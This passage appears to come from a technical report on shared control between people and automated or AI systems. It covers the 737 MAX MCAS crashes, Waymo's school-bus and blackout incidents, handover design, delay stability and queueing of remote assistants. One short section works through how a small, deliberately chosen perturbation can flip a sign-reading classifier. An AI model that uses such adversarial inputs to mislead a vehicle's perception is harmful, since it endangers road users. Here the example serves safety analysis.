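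MCAS first activated after the flaps were up, moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew later extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them, after which MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

The captain kept trimming the nose back up but did not tell the first officer how often. The first officer took more than a minute to find the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. In the next 2 minutes and 41 seconds, while he worked through it, MCAS activated ten times. The checklist was for a different problem. One step required stable, trimmed flight, which the repeated activations prevented. That step also defined unreliable airspeed as a difference of more than 20 knots, and the two pilots' readings were only about 15 knots apart. Meanwhile, air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes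 because nobody had declared an emergency.

By this stage, MCAS was receiving a false angle-ofattack reading, the captain knew he had to keep trimming, and the first officer was trying to solve an airspeed problem. The captain then handed over control without describing the trimming. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

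#### The crew response that Boeing assumed

Boeing classified an uncommanded MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Because of this classification, Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, which might have revealed how much depended on a single sensor. The classification also relied on assumptions about pilots, which KNKT and the NTSB compared with the recorded flights.

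| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond within three seconds | The captain of flight 610 pulled the column in under two seconds, but first used electric trim after ten |
| Pilots trim away the extra force on the column | The captain usually did; the first officer trimmed too little |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches | The previous crew did so after three movements; the crew of flight 610 never did |
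| Repeated activations are no worse than one, because pilots correct each of them | Each activation required a new correction while alerts and radio calls continued |

KNKT points out that the pilots were responding to the force on the column because they had no direct sign that MCAS was active. Pulling the column was a natural first reaction, but it did not stop the stabiliser. At its normal rate, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81° in three seconds, so it reached its limit of 2.5° in a little over nine. A pilot who pulled at once but waited ten seconds to trim had about three times as much movement to undo as under Boeing's three-second assumption.

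The test method made the assumptions look safer than they were. In its simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with a stick shaker or airspeed and altitude alerts. KNKT also found that the simulated movement stopped at 0.6°, the limit at high speed, although MCAS could move the stabiliser 2.5° at low speed. However, the NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, and the classification stayed the same.

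#### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second accident shows that telling pilots about a hazard may not be enough. In November 2018 the US aviation regulator ordered a flight manual change that described the repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off once they had used them. Four months later, the left sensor's reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's. The NTSB attributes this to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the sensor's vane.

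The crew used the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down. The pilots had to keep pulling back, and according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, they confirmed that manual trim was not working. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the switches were on again. Another automatic nose-down command followed five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

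Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, according to *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023). The French accident investigators, BEA (2023), agreed with the report's conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. Better crew performance might have changed the outcome, but Boeing's safety case depended on a particular level of crew performance, so any shortfall also counts against the safety case.

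Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, only once per event, and never with more force than pilots can counter with the column.

### What changes with an AI module

An engineer could work out from the rules of MCAS which readings would trigger it. With a learned module this is much harder, because small changes in the input can flip the output. Imagine a very simple sign reader that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. It adds the results to get a score s, and then computes

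p(sign shows 80) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If every pixel changes by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, s falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, and the probability drops to 5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.05. Ordinary camera noise would therefore rarely change this reader's decision, but an attacker who knew the weights could change it. Real image classifiers are far more complex, but many have a similar weakness. Wen also lists sensitivity to noise and to deliberately chosen inputs among the problems of using AI in process plants.

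When an AI module's output flips between values, the control loop turns those changes into physical movement. If a car's sign reader alternates between speed limits of 80 and 60 from one camera frame to the next, the car slows and speeds up for no reason the driver can see. Designers can require several matching frames before changing the set speed, but this delays the car's response to new signs.

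The same formula can produce confident errors outside the operating conditions. Suppose all scores in training were between −4 and 4, so that confidence never exceeded 98%. An advertisement on the back of a lorry might score 20. The module would then treat it as a speed limit with a confidence about two parts in a billion short of 100%. Showing this figure to the driver would make the error more convincing. The loop needs a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data, because a confidence score does not measure that. No single number can provide this check for camera images, but for MCAS a simple limit could have done so, since 74.5° is not a believable angle of attack for an airliner climbing normally after take-off.

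An AI module may also offer an explanation, but the operator needs time to read it. Reading a 40-word explanation at 240 words a minute takes ten seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time. The first officer of flight 610 faced the same problem with a printed checklist, because MCAS activated roughly every 15 seconds while he was reading.

### Whether showing more helps

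The pooled experiments described earlier do not clearly support displaying an AI's confidence or explanations. They mainly used separate tasks rather than a running control loop, so they provide little evidence on whether such displays would help a driver or pilot detect an AI error in time to correct it.

Accident investigations give some reason to be cautious about showing operators more information. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their responses. It compares the 737 MAX crews with the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages on that flight did not help the pilots quickly diagnose the blocked airspeed probes. The NTSB recommended tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. This suggests that a short instruction from an AI module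 in a fast loop, such as "check speed limit", may be more useful than an explanation of how the module read a speed-limit sign.

A simulator experiment could test which display best helps operators correct AI errors. Researchers could insert errors at unpredictable times, both inside and outside the AI's operating conditions, and show different groups of operators the output alone, with a confidence level, or with a short explanation. They would need to count how many errors each group corrected before the process became unrecoverable. They would also need to count how often each group rejected correct outputs, because operators would also catch more errors if a display made them distrust everything.

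## Who is in command: shared authority, overrides and handovers

Controllers that agree about the situation can still fail if each leaves a decision to another, or if two act on it at once. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues) describes research at MIT on identifying four faults in how a team divides authority: gaps, overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches. STPA-Teaming, an extension of the hazard analysis method STPA, is a systematic way to search for them.

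We can tell them apart by counting the agents who can put a particular decision, such as how far to turn a rudder, into effect at a given moment. In a gap, no agent can. In an overlap, two or more can, and no rule settles disagreements between them. In a faulty transfer, there may be exactly one such agent throughout, but the wrong agent has control, or the agents disagree about who has it. In a mismatch, one agent has control and everybody knows which, but someone else is accountable for the result.

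### Gaps and overlaps

A decision can go unmade for a while when a driverless car leaves it to a person who is busy with other cars. This happened to Waymo's taxis during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and that answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

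Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, and that in over 96% of the stops the car resumed driving by itself.

In a hypothetical example of such a queue, ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and a car that joins after half an hour will wait seven and a half minutes. The same ten people might have plenty of spare time on a normal day, when cars need help one at a time. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

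In the 737 MAX accidents, the pilots and MCAS both had authority over the stabiliser and kept reversing each other's trim. Overlapping authority can be deliberate, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel, but then the designer has to decide in advance how to resolve conflicts between them.

### A faulty transfer on a destroyer

In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait. No AI was involved. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the commanding officer wanted the helmsman to keep the steering and a sailor at the neighbouring lee helm station to take over the throttles. While carrying out the order, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. They also uncoupled the two throttles, which had been moving together.

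Before the McCain collision, which killed ten sailors, the helmsman reported a loss of steering, but the steering worked at all times from another console. Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* attributes the ship's turn into the tanker's path to the perceived loss of steering, unequal thrust from the mismatched throttles, and a brief but significant rudder command from a further station, after steering. Because of the faulty transfer, rudder commands were coming from this additional station while the bridge crew were still trying to regain control.

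NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. A contributing factor was the crew's use of a backup manual steering mode, which allowed one station to take the steering without the other's agreement. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision* reports the Navy's findings that several of the bridge crew lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control between stations, and that senior officers did not question the helmsman's report. A display at every station showing which one had the steering would have addressed the immediate confusion only if the crew had known to look at it.

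### When one agent acts and another answers for it

When a driver supervises automated steering, the AI module steers throughout the journey, but the driver is responsible for a collision. If she does not watch, she learns of an error only from its consequences, so her responsibility creates a monitoring task that neither she nor the AI module would have if she steered herself. To monitor the steering, she needs to know what the AI module is about to do and have attention to spare and enough time to intervene.

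Neogi and colleagues give an example from aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. Researchers found these aircraft hard to control as they slowed to a hover, which led to proposals for an automatic hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the pilot has less flying to do but may have to check the displays often to see whether it is on and what it is doing.

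Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulated the monitoring that is added when one agent has authority over a task and another has responsibility for it. In their model, five small electric aircraft made 60 delivery flights in a day, and one had a failing battery. If nobody noticed, that aircraft would eventually take off without enough energy for the trip. None of the forms of monitoring tested was perfect. Accuracy depended on which agents had which information and when they checked. The checks also added to the agents' workload, and when it rose, agents put off checks until it was too late. Because the agents were computer models, boredom and inattention played no part in the result, but they would presumably make real monitoring worse.

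Missed checks are also hard to notice, because forgetting to check a working autopilot has no immediate effect, unlike forgetting to lower the landing gear. Airlines have responded by making monitoring an explicit duty in crew procedures. Neogi and colleagues add that a much-cited report by Fitts called people poor *passive* monitors, which is a narrower claim than calling them poor monitors in general. A job that requires people to use what they observe may therefore suit them better than one that only requires watching.

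Monitoring cannot fix every mismatch. If the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear what the pilot could do to recover. Making the pilot responsible for that failure would add a monitoring task without improving safety, so the designer has to prevent the failure instead.

These arrangements are becoming more common in aerospace designs. In *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) examined 101 interactions between controllers and described nine patterns, several of which involve sharing or moving authority. They report that systems not yet in service tended to show more of these patterns, although the sample may not be representative.

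### Combining two commands

When a person and an AI module both steer, the designer needs a rule that combines their commands into one. Blending, the input mixing described earlier, weights the person's command by a and the AI module's by 1 − a, then adds them to get the combined command u.

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. The driver steers left (−1) and the AI module steers right (+1), and either would avoid it. With a = 0.5,

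u = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0,

and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

Adjusting the weight does not help much. With these two commands, u = 1 − 2a. If the car needs a command of at least 0.6 in either direction to get past the obstacle, every a between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. Blending avoids the obstacle only when one party has at least 0.8 of the weight, which is close to giving that party full control.

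Blending works when every command between two safe commands is also safe. If the driver brakes at 0.5 and the AI module at 0.7, and both are safe, then 0.6 is safe too. Averaging also reduces error in this case. If the two errors are independent and have the same typical size, their equally weighted average is typically about 70% of that size. The obstacle removes this advantage because it splits the safe steering commands into two groups, and steering between them leads to a collision. A designer can avoid this problem by having the driver and the AI module agree on a side first, then blending only how sharply they turn.

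| Method | Driver steers left, AI module steers right | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | The car goes straight on | Two good plans average to a bad one |
| Switching | The car follows whichever is in command | Control changes too often, or at a bad moment |
| Priority rule | The car follows the higher-ranked agent | That agent is wrong, or its priority runs out |
| Force feedback | The wheel follows the stronger push | There is too little time or strength to settle it |

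Switching control between the parties avoids averaging their commands only if the switches are rare. A rule that gives control to whichever party seems more certain might change its choice several times a second. The car is too heavy to follow each change, so it would go roughly straight on, as it does with blending. Designers can set a minimum time between switches, but then any bad choice lasts at least that long.

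Cruise control follows a priority rule in which the brake pedal always overrides the set speed. Drivers learn this quickly and engineers can test it easily. A priority rule also has to specify how long the override lasts. Cruise control stays off until the driver turns it back on, whereas a pilot's trim switches overrode the original MCAS for only five seconds at a time.

With force feedback, as with blending, equal and opposite inputs cancel, but the driver immediately feels the disagreement through the steering wheel and can push harder or give way. She may not have time to respond, though, and she may mistake a light push for a rut in the road. The machine's force needs an upper limit so that she can overpower it. The control she is using must also affect the outcome, whereas on flight 610 pulling the column did not stop the stabiliser.

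### The steps of a handover

Traded control avoids these conflicts by having one party in command at a time, but it then depends on the handover. Take a car that steers itself on the motorway and has to return control to the driver at the exit:

1. The car detects that its operating conditions will end in two kilometres. This is the trigger. A fault can also trigger a handover, with much less warning, and so can a driver who takes hold of the wheel.
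2. The car gives notice: what it is handing over, by when, and anything unusual, such as a strong crosswind it has been correcting for.
3. The driver accepts by a deliberate act, for example by holding the wheel and pressing a button. A hand on the wheel is not enough, because a sleeping driver's hand may rest there.
4. The car checks that the driver's controls match its current commands, and passes over authority.
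5. The car confirms who is in command. Pilots do this aloud: one says "I have control" and the other answers "You have control".
6. If the driver does not accept, the car keeps authority, repeats the request more urgently and then slows down and stops in a safe place.

How much notice a driver needs depends on how long people take to regain control. When the captain of flight 610 handed over control, he left out the unusual part of the notice, which was the trimming. The matching in step 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns lever and switch positions rather than anybody's decision. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* describes a pilot who skipped it while remotely flying a US border patrol drone, with no AI involved. He moved control from one console to another in a hurry and without the checklist, which required him to set the second console's levers to match those on the first.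 A lever on the second console was in the position that stops fuel flow, so the console cut off the drone's fuel when it took over. The procedures also called for a second person to help with the checklist, but nobody did.

The worst design mistake in step 6 is to have the machine give up authority at the deadline whether or not the driver has accepted, because a late response then leaves nobody in control. The machine can keep authority only if it can still do something safe. Engineers classify driverless taxis like Waymo's as Level 4, which means the system has to manage failures and stop safely by itself. A supervised car comes with no such guarantee. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback such as holding its height and heading until somebody responds.

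A machine also needs to be able to reject a handover from a person. If a driver tries to switch on automated steering in snow that the car was not designed for, the car should leave it off and make it obvious that she is still steering.

### The robotaxi and the school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

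An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then passed it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

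The AI module had correctly stopped, detected that it was uncertain and sent the assistant the right question, but the assistant's mistake then removed this protection. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so handing the decision to a person does not in itself make it safer.

By Waymo's account, the car could have rejected the assistant's answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published five weeks after the incident, describes such answers as advice that the system can use or reject. Earlier, Waymo (2024) wrote that the car is in control at all times and keeps using other information even after it receives an answer. But a car that requests help because it is uncertain will tend to follow the answer, and if it nearly always does, the advice works like a command. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi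 and the remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, because a regulator can learn little from the label "advice" about how often the car acts on a wrong answer.

A calculation with invented figures shows why refusing can be correct even when the assistant is reliable. Suppose the car puts the probability of a school bus with active signals at 80%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

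(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%.

The answer has greatly changed the car's estimate, but there is still about a 1 in 13 chance that children are boarding. If passing them is a thousand times worse than waiting a little longer, the car should go only when the probability is below about 0.1%. For now it should stay where it is and either ask someone else or wait for the bus to leave. Even a second "No" would lower the probability only to about 0.2%, and that figure would be less reliable than it looks because both assistants would be looking at the same video.

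The assistant also needed a way to refuse. Waymo's assistants respond to specific requests rather than monitoring cars continuously, so they haven't seen what led up to each scene. An assistant who is unsure should be able to answer "can't tell", and the car should treat that as a reason to stay stopped. The case for letting the car refuse is still stronger, because it had been watching the bus and could keep watching after the answer arrived.

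Responsibility lay with Waymo, not with either of them. A Waymo help page that Koopman quotes calls the car "responsible for its own driving at all times", but a car cannot answer to a regulator, so Waymo does. In December 2025, after earlier school bus incidents, Waymo had notified the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, of a software recall for 3,067 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

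### Who should have the last word

Those who want a person to have final authority point to situations that no designer foresaw. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A machine that could overrule the pilots would have needed a correct rule for a malfunction that no procedure covered. Because the study included only successes, it cannot show how often pilots made a manageable problem worse.

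Another argument concerns responsibility. If a pilot is held responsible for the flight but a machine can block her commands, she may be blamed for something she tried to prevent.

But in the cases of the destroyer, the drone and the school bus, a person gave a command that the system should have blocked or at least questioned. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, go further and propose that an AI system working with a person should put shared goals first, such as those of a commander, even when they conflict with the person's own local goals. They also argue that insisting on complete control is no solution because it is unattainable in open environments. Their criteria are at an early stage and have not yet been tested in a study with participants.

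Their proposal is risky because the machine has to judge what the shared goal requires. MCAS was meant to avoid stalls, a goal every pilot shares, but it overruled two crews because of false sensor readings. A check on the drone's levers would have been much safer to build. It only had to compare two consoles, without any understanding of the flight, and a false alarm would have delayed the pilot by a few seconds. Whether to block a command therefore depends on how good the evidence against it is and on what happens if the block is a mistake.

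Many blocks can also be soft, meaning that the operator can override them with extra effort. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits of bank and pitch, whereas the Boeing 777 resists with extra force that the pilot can overcome. A soft block catches slips, because few people push hard against a control by accident, but it does not stop a person who is confident and wrong, as the assistant in Michigan may have been. Those cases call for a hard block, such as an automatic filter on commands, but only where engineers can show that the filter's evidence is better than the person's.

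Assigning final authority separately for each command makes more sense than giving it to the person or the machine for everything. When a car is passing a school bus, either the car or the assistant should be able to keep it stopped, and both should have to agree before it moves. At a dark junction in San Francisco, the same rule would leave cars blocking the road whenever the assistants were busy, so the car needs authority to proceed on its own evidence once it has waited its turn.

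## Delay, stability and the limits of human response

An operator with clear authority and an accurate picture of the situation can still lose control of a process by responding too late. In continuous steering, a few tenths of a second of extra delay can start an oscillation. An operator who answers queries from a fleet of machines may receive them faster than anyone could answer, and the delay can then grow to minutes.

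### Why delay destabilises feedback

When a crosswind pushes a car to the right, the driver steers left to stay in her lane. If the steering responds at once, she can ease off as the car nears the centre of the lane. If it responds half a second late, the car is still following her earlier command when it reaches the centre, so it carries on to the left. She then steers right, and the delay makes the car overshoot again.

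In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured how people track a moving target with a control stick. People adjusted to the machine, for example by anticipating more when it was sluggish, so person and machine together behaved in much the same way across many different machines. McRuer's crossover model describes the combination:

rate of correction now = ω × (error τ seconds ago).

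The total delay τ includes the person's reaction time and any lag in the machine. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second, measures how quickly the person and machine together correct errors. They remove most of an error that fluctuates at frequencies below ω, but little of one that fluctuates faster.

A correction starts to reinforce the error when it lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees. The rule above uses up 90 of those degrees even without delay, because a position lags a quarter of a cycle behind its own rate of change. The delay uses up more, and the remainder is the phase margin:

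phase margin in degrees = 90 − 57.3·ω·τ,

where 57.3 converts radians to degrees. At ω = 3, one cycle takes about two seconds, and solving the model for three delays gives these results:

| Total delay | Phase margin | What happens to an oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 38° | Shrinks to a tenth in about 2 seconds |
| 0.5 s | 4° | Shrinks to a tenth in about 35 seconds |
| 0.6 s | −13° | Grows |

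A 0.2-second delay, whether from an AI module processing a camera image or from a network link, is enough to move the loop from the first row to the second. An AI module with this delay might well pass a component test if it gives the right answer.

The driver can recover the lost margin by correcting more gently. At a delay of 0.5 seconds, lowering ω from 3 to 1.8 restores the margin to 38 degrees, but gusts then push the car further off course before she brings it back. She also has to know that the delay has changed. If she learned to drive with the shorter delay, she will at first correct too hard.

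The same arithmetic explains why remote driving is difficult. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its assistants in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad. Remote driving would incur this delay twice, once for the video and once for the command. That adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to a human delay of perhaps 0.3, for a total of about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. At ω = 3, the model becomes unstable at 0.52 seconds. This limit does not apply to Waymo's assistants because they don't steer.

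*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies and finds average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla, which gave no figure, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The report also treats these delays as a danger when staff only give advice. That seems overstated for a car that is already stopped, because a tenth of a second is negligible compared with the time a person needs to look at the scene and answer.

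### Pilot-induced oscillation

In October 1977 the Space Shuttle prototype *Enterprise* began to oscillate in pitch and roll as its pilot, Fred Haise, tried to land it. It bounced before he got it down safely. Engineers found that delays in the flight control system, which used no AI, were among the causes. NASA later flew a modified F-8 fighter with adjustable delays to study how much lag a pilot could tolerate.

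In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections sustain the oscillation, although the same technique might work well in an aircraft that responded faster. It often begins near the ground, because pilots correct more briskly when the task demands precision, which raises the crossover frequency. With a total delay of 0.4 seconds, the phase margin is 44 degrees at a crossover frequency of 2 rad/s, but only 10 degrees at 3.5 rad/s, and it is negative at 4 rad/s. A pilot can therefore fly for an hour without any sign of trouble, then lose stability in the last few seconds by correcting more briskly.

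Control surfaces also have a maximum speed. A surface that can move at 30 degrees per second can follow a swing of 10 degrees either way at 3 rad/s, but it falls behind on larger swings at that frequency, and the lag grows as the pilot pushes harder. The usual remedy is to ease off or briefly let go of the stick, which is hard to do just before landing.

### When the operator and the AI both adapt

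A driver and a lane-keeping system can repeatedly overcorrect together even when the steering has no delay. Suppose a steady crosswind requires 10 units of steering effort and each of them supplies 3. The total is 4 short, and either one could correct it alone by adding 4. But both detect the shortfall and both add 4, which raises the total to 14. Both then subtract 4, which returns the total to 6, and the cycle repeats.

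If the driver closes a fraction k₁ of the gap at each step and the AI module closes a fraction k₂, then

next gap = (1 − k₁ − k₂) × present gap.

If the driver and the AI module each try to close the whole gap at every step (k₁ = k₂ = 1), the gap changes sign each time and never closes. If the module closes only a tenth of the gap while the driver closes all of it, each gap is a tenth the size of the last and the steering settles quickly. Two parties that adapt at the same speed can also settle if both are slow enough. When each closes half the gap (k₁ = k₂ = 0.5), it disappears in one step. The danger arises when both adapt quickly, and any delay in what they observe lowers the adaptation speed at which it begins. A designer can avoid it by making the module adapt much more slowly than the driver, who can then get used to its nearly constant behaviour.

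### How long drivers take to resume control

Taking over from automated steering takes longer than the responses in McRuer's experiments, because the driver may have to look up, find the wheel and work out what the traffic is doing. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time, which usually means the time from the car's request to the driver's first steering or braking. The average was a little under three seconds, but averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment, and slower when they were using a phone or another handheld device. The spread of times also grew with the mean, so conditions that slowed the average driver tended to slow the slowest drivers even more.

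Urgency partly explains the short average, since many experiments gave drivers only a few seconds before a collision. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take back control at their own pace, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they first touch the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that this took 35 to 40 seconds from when the automation switched off.

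A designer has to plan for slow drivers, and the mean takeover time gives little information about them. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, with a median of 2.5 seconds, a log standard deviation of 0.5 and therefore a mean of 2.8 seconds. If the car gives ten seconds' notice, about 28 drivers in 10,000 will respond too late. Now suppose a new alarm lowers the median to 2 seconds but confuses some people, raising the log standard deviation to 0.7. The mean falls to 2.6 seconds, but 108 drivers in 10,000 now respond too late, almost four times as many. An experiment with 30 participants would probably show the lower mean but not the increase in late responses.

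UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins a fallback manoeuvre. This is sensible only because there is a fallback, since no amount of notice is enough for a driver who has fallen asleep.

Human responses can be very slow among passengers in driverless taxis, who have no duty to take over. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes a man whom firefighters woke nearly an hour after his six-minute Waymo trip ended. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to rouse him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital.

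### Attention as a queue

A remote assistant adds another source of delay, because she may be busy with a different car when the request arrives. Queueing theory gives the average wait for a single operator when requests arrive at random and take varying times to handle:

average wait = s·ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the operator's time that requests take up. If s is 30 seconds and the operator is busy half the time, a request waits 30 seconds on average. At 90% busy it waits four and a half minutes, and at 100% the queue grows without limit. A manager who sees an operator idle for half her shift may want to give her more cars, but the idle time is what keeps the waits short.

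The number of vehicles one person can support depends on how often each vehicle needs help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants would be fully occupied if each car asked for help every 21 minutes. Neither Waymo nor any of the other six companies in the Markey report publishes the actual rate of requests.

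Pooling the assistants, so that any free one can take the next request, works very well as long as the cars get into difficulty independently. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour. That makes an average of 50 requests a minute, and the number would typically vary by only about seven. Staff who could handle 140 a minute would almost never fall behind. The calculation no longer holds when one cause affects hundreds of cars together, just as a backup can fail along with the main system when both rely on the same radar.

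A queue for the operator's attention is more dangerous when aircraft are waiting, because they cannot stop. Neogi and colleagues expect that one operator overseeing several fast, heavy automated aircraft would interact with them differently from a pilot or an airline dispatcher, and that this would raise different safety concerns. If two of the aircraft need help at once, the second has to fly safely by itself until the operator is free.

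### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Over the next eleven hours, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and by Waymo's account they had no notable trouble at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

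At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm it suspended the ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

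*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue while a fire unit was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Earlier that afternoon, firefighters on their way to the substation had lost time moving a Waymo car. One public transport vehicle was 41 minutes late.

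The hotline added a second queue, where delays could be much longer than average. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged five minutes, but one staff member spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

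The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused cars with stops, since Waymo reported 1,593 stops by a much smaller number of cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

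A shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Waymo's Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch* also blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity. If the network was slow or patchy, extra staff would have helped less. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS points out that a complete loss of wireless communication would have left the cars with no remote help.

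### How a backlog grows and clears

Waymo has not published how many requests it received that evening or how many assistants were available, so any calculation needs assumptions. This example assumes that 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request and that 200 requests arrive each minute. Only the number of assistants comes from Waymo, and that figure dates from two months later.

70 assistants × 2 requests a minute = 140 answered a minute

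(200 − 140) × 30 minutes = 1,800 requests waiting

1,800 / 140 ≈ 13 minutes' wait for the next car.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, the assistants reduce the queue by only 40 a minute and need another 45 minutes to clear it. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars were still on the streets, and those heading to a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

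The result depends heavily on handling time. At 20 seconds per request, the same staff could answer 210 requests a minute and no lasting backlog would form. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", so an estimate of 30 seconds is probably too high for a normal day, though perhaps not for a crowded junction without lights.

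The calculation also exaggerates the queue, because 1,800 is more than twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. A car that is waiting for an answer has no reason to send another request, so the queue levels off. If each of N cars sends its next request on average T minutes after the last answer, and the staff answer μ requests a minute, an overloaded queue settles at about

L = N − μT cars, with a wait of L/μ minutes.

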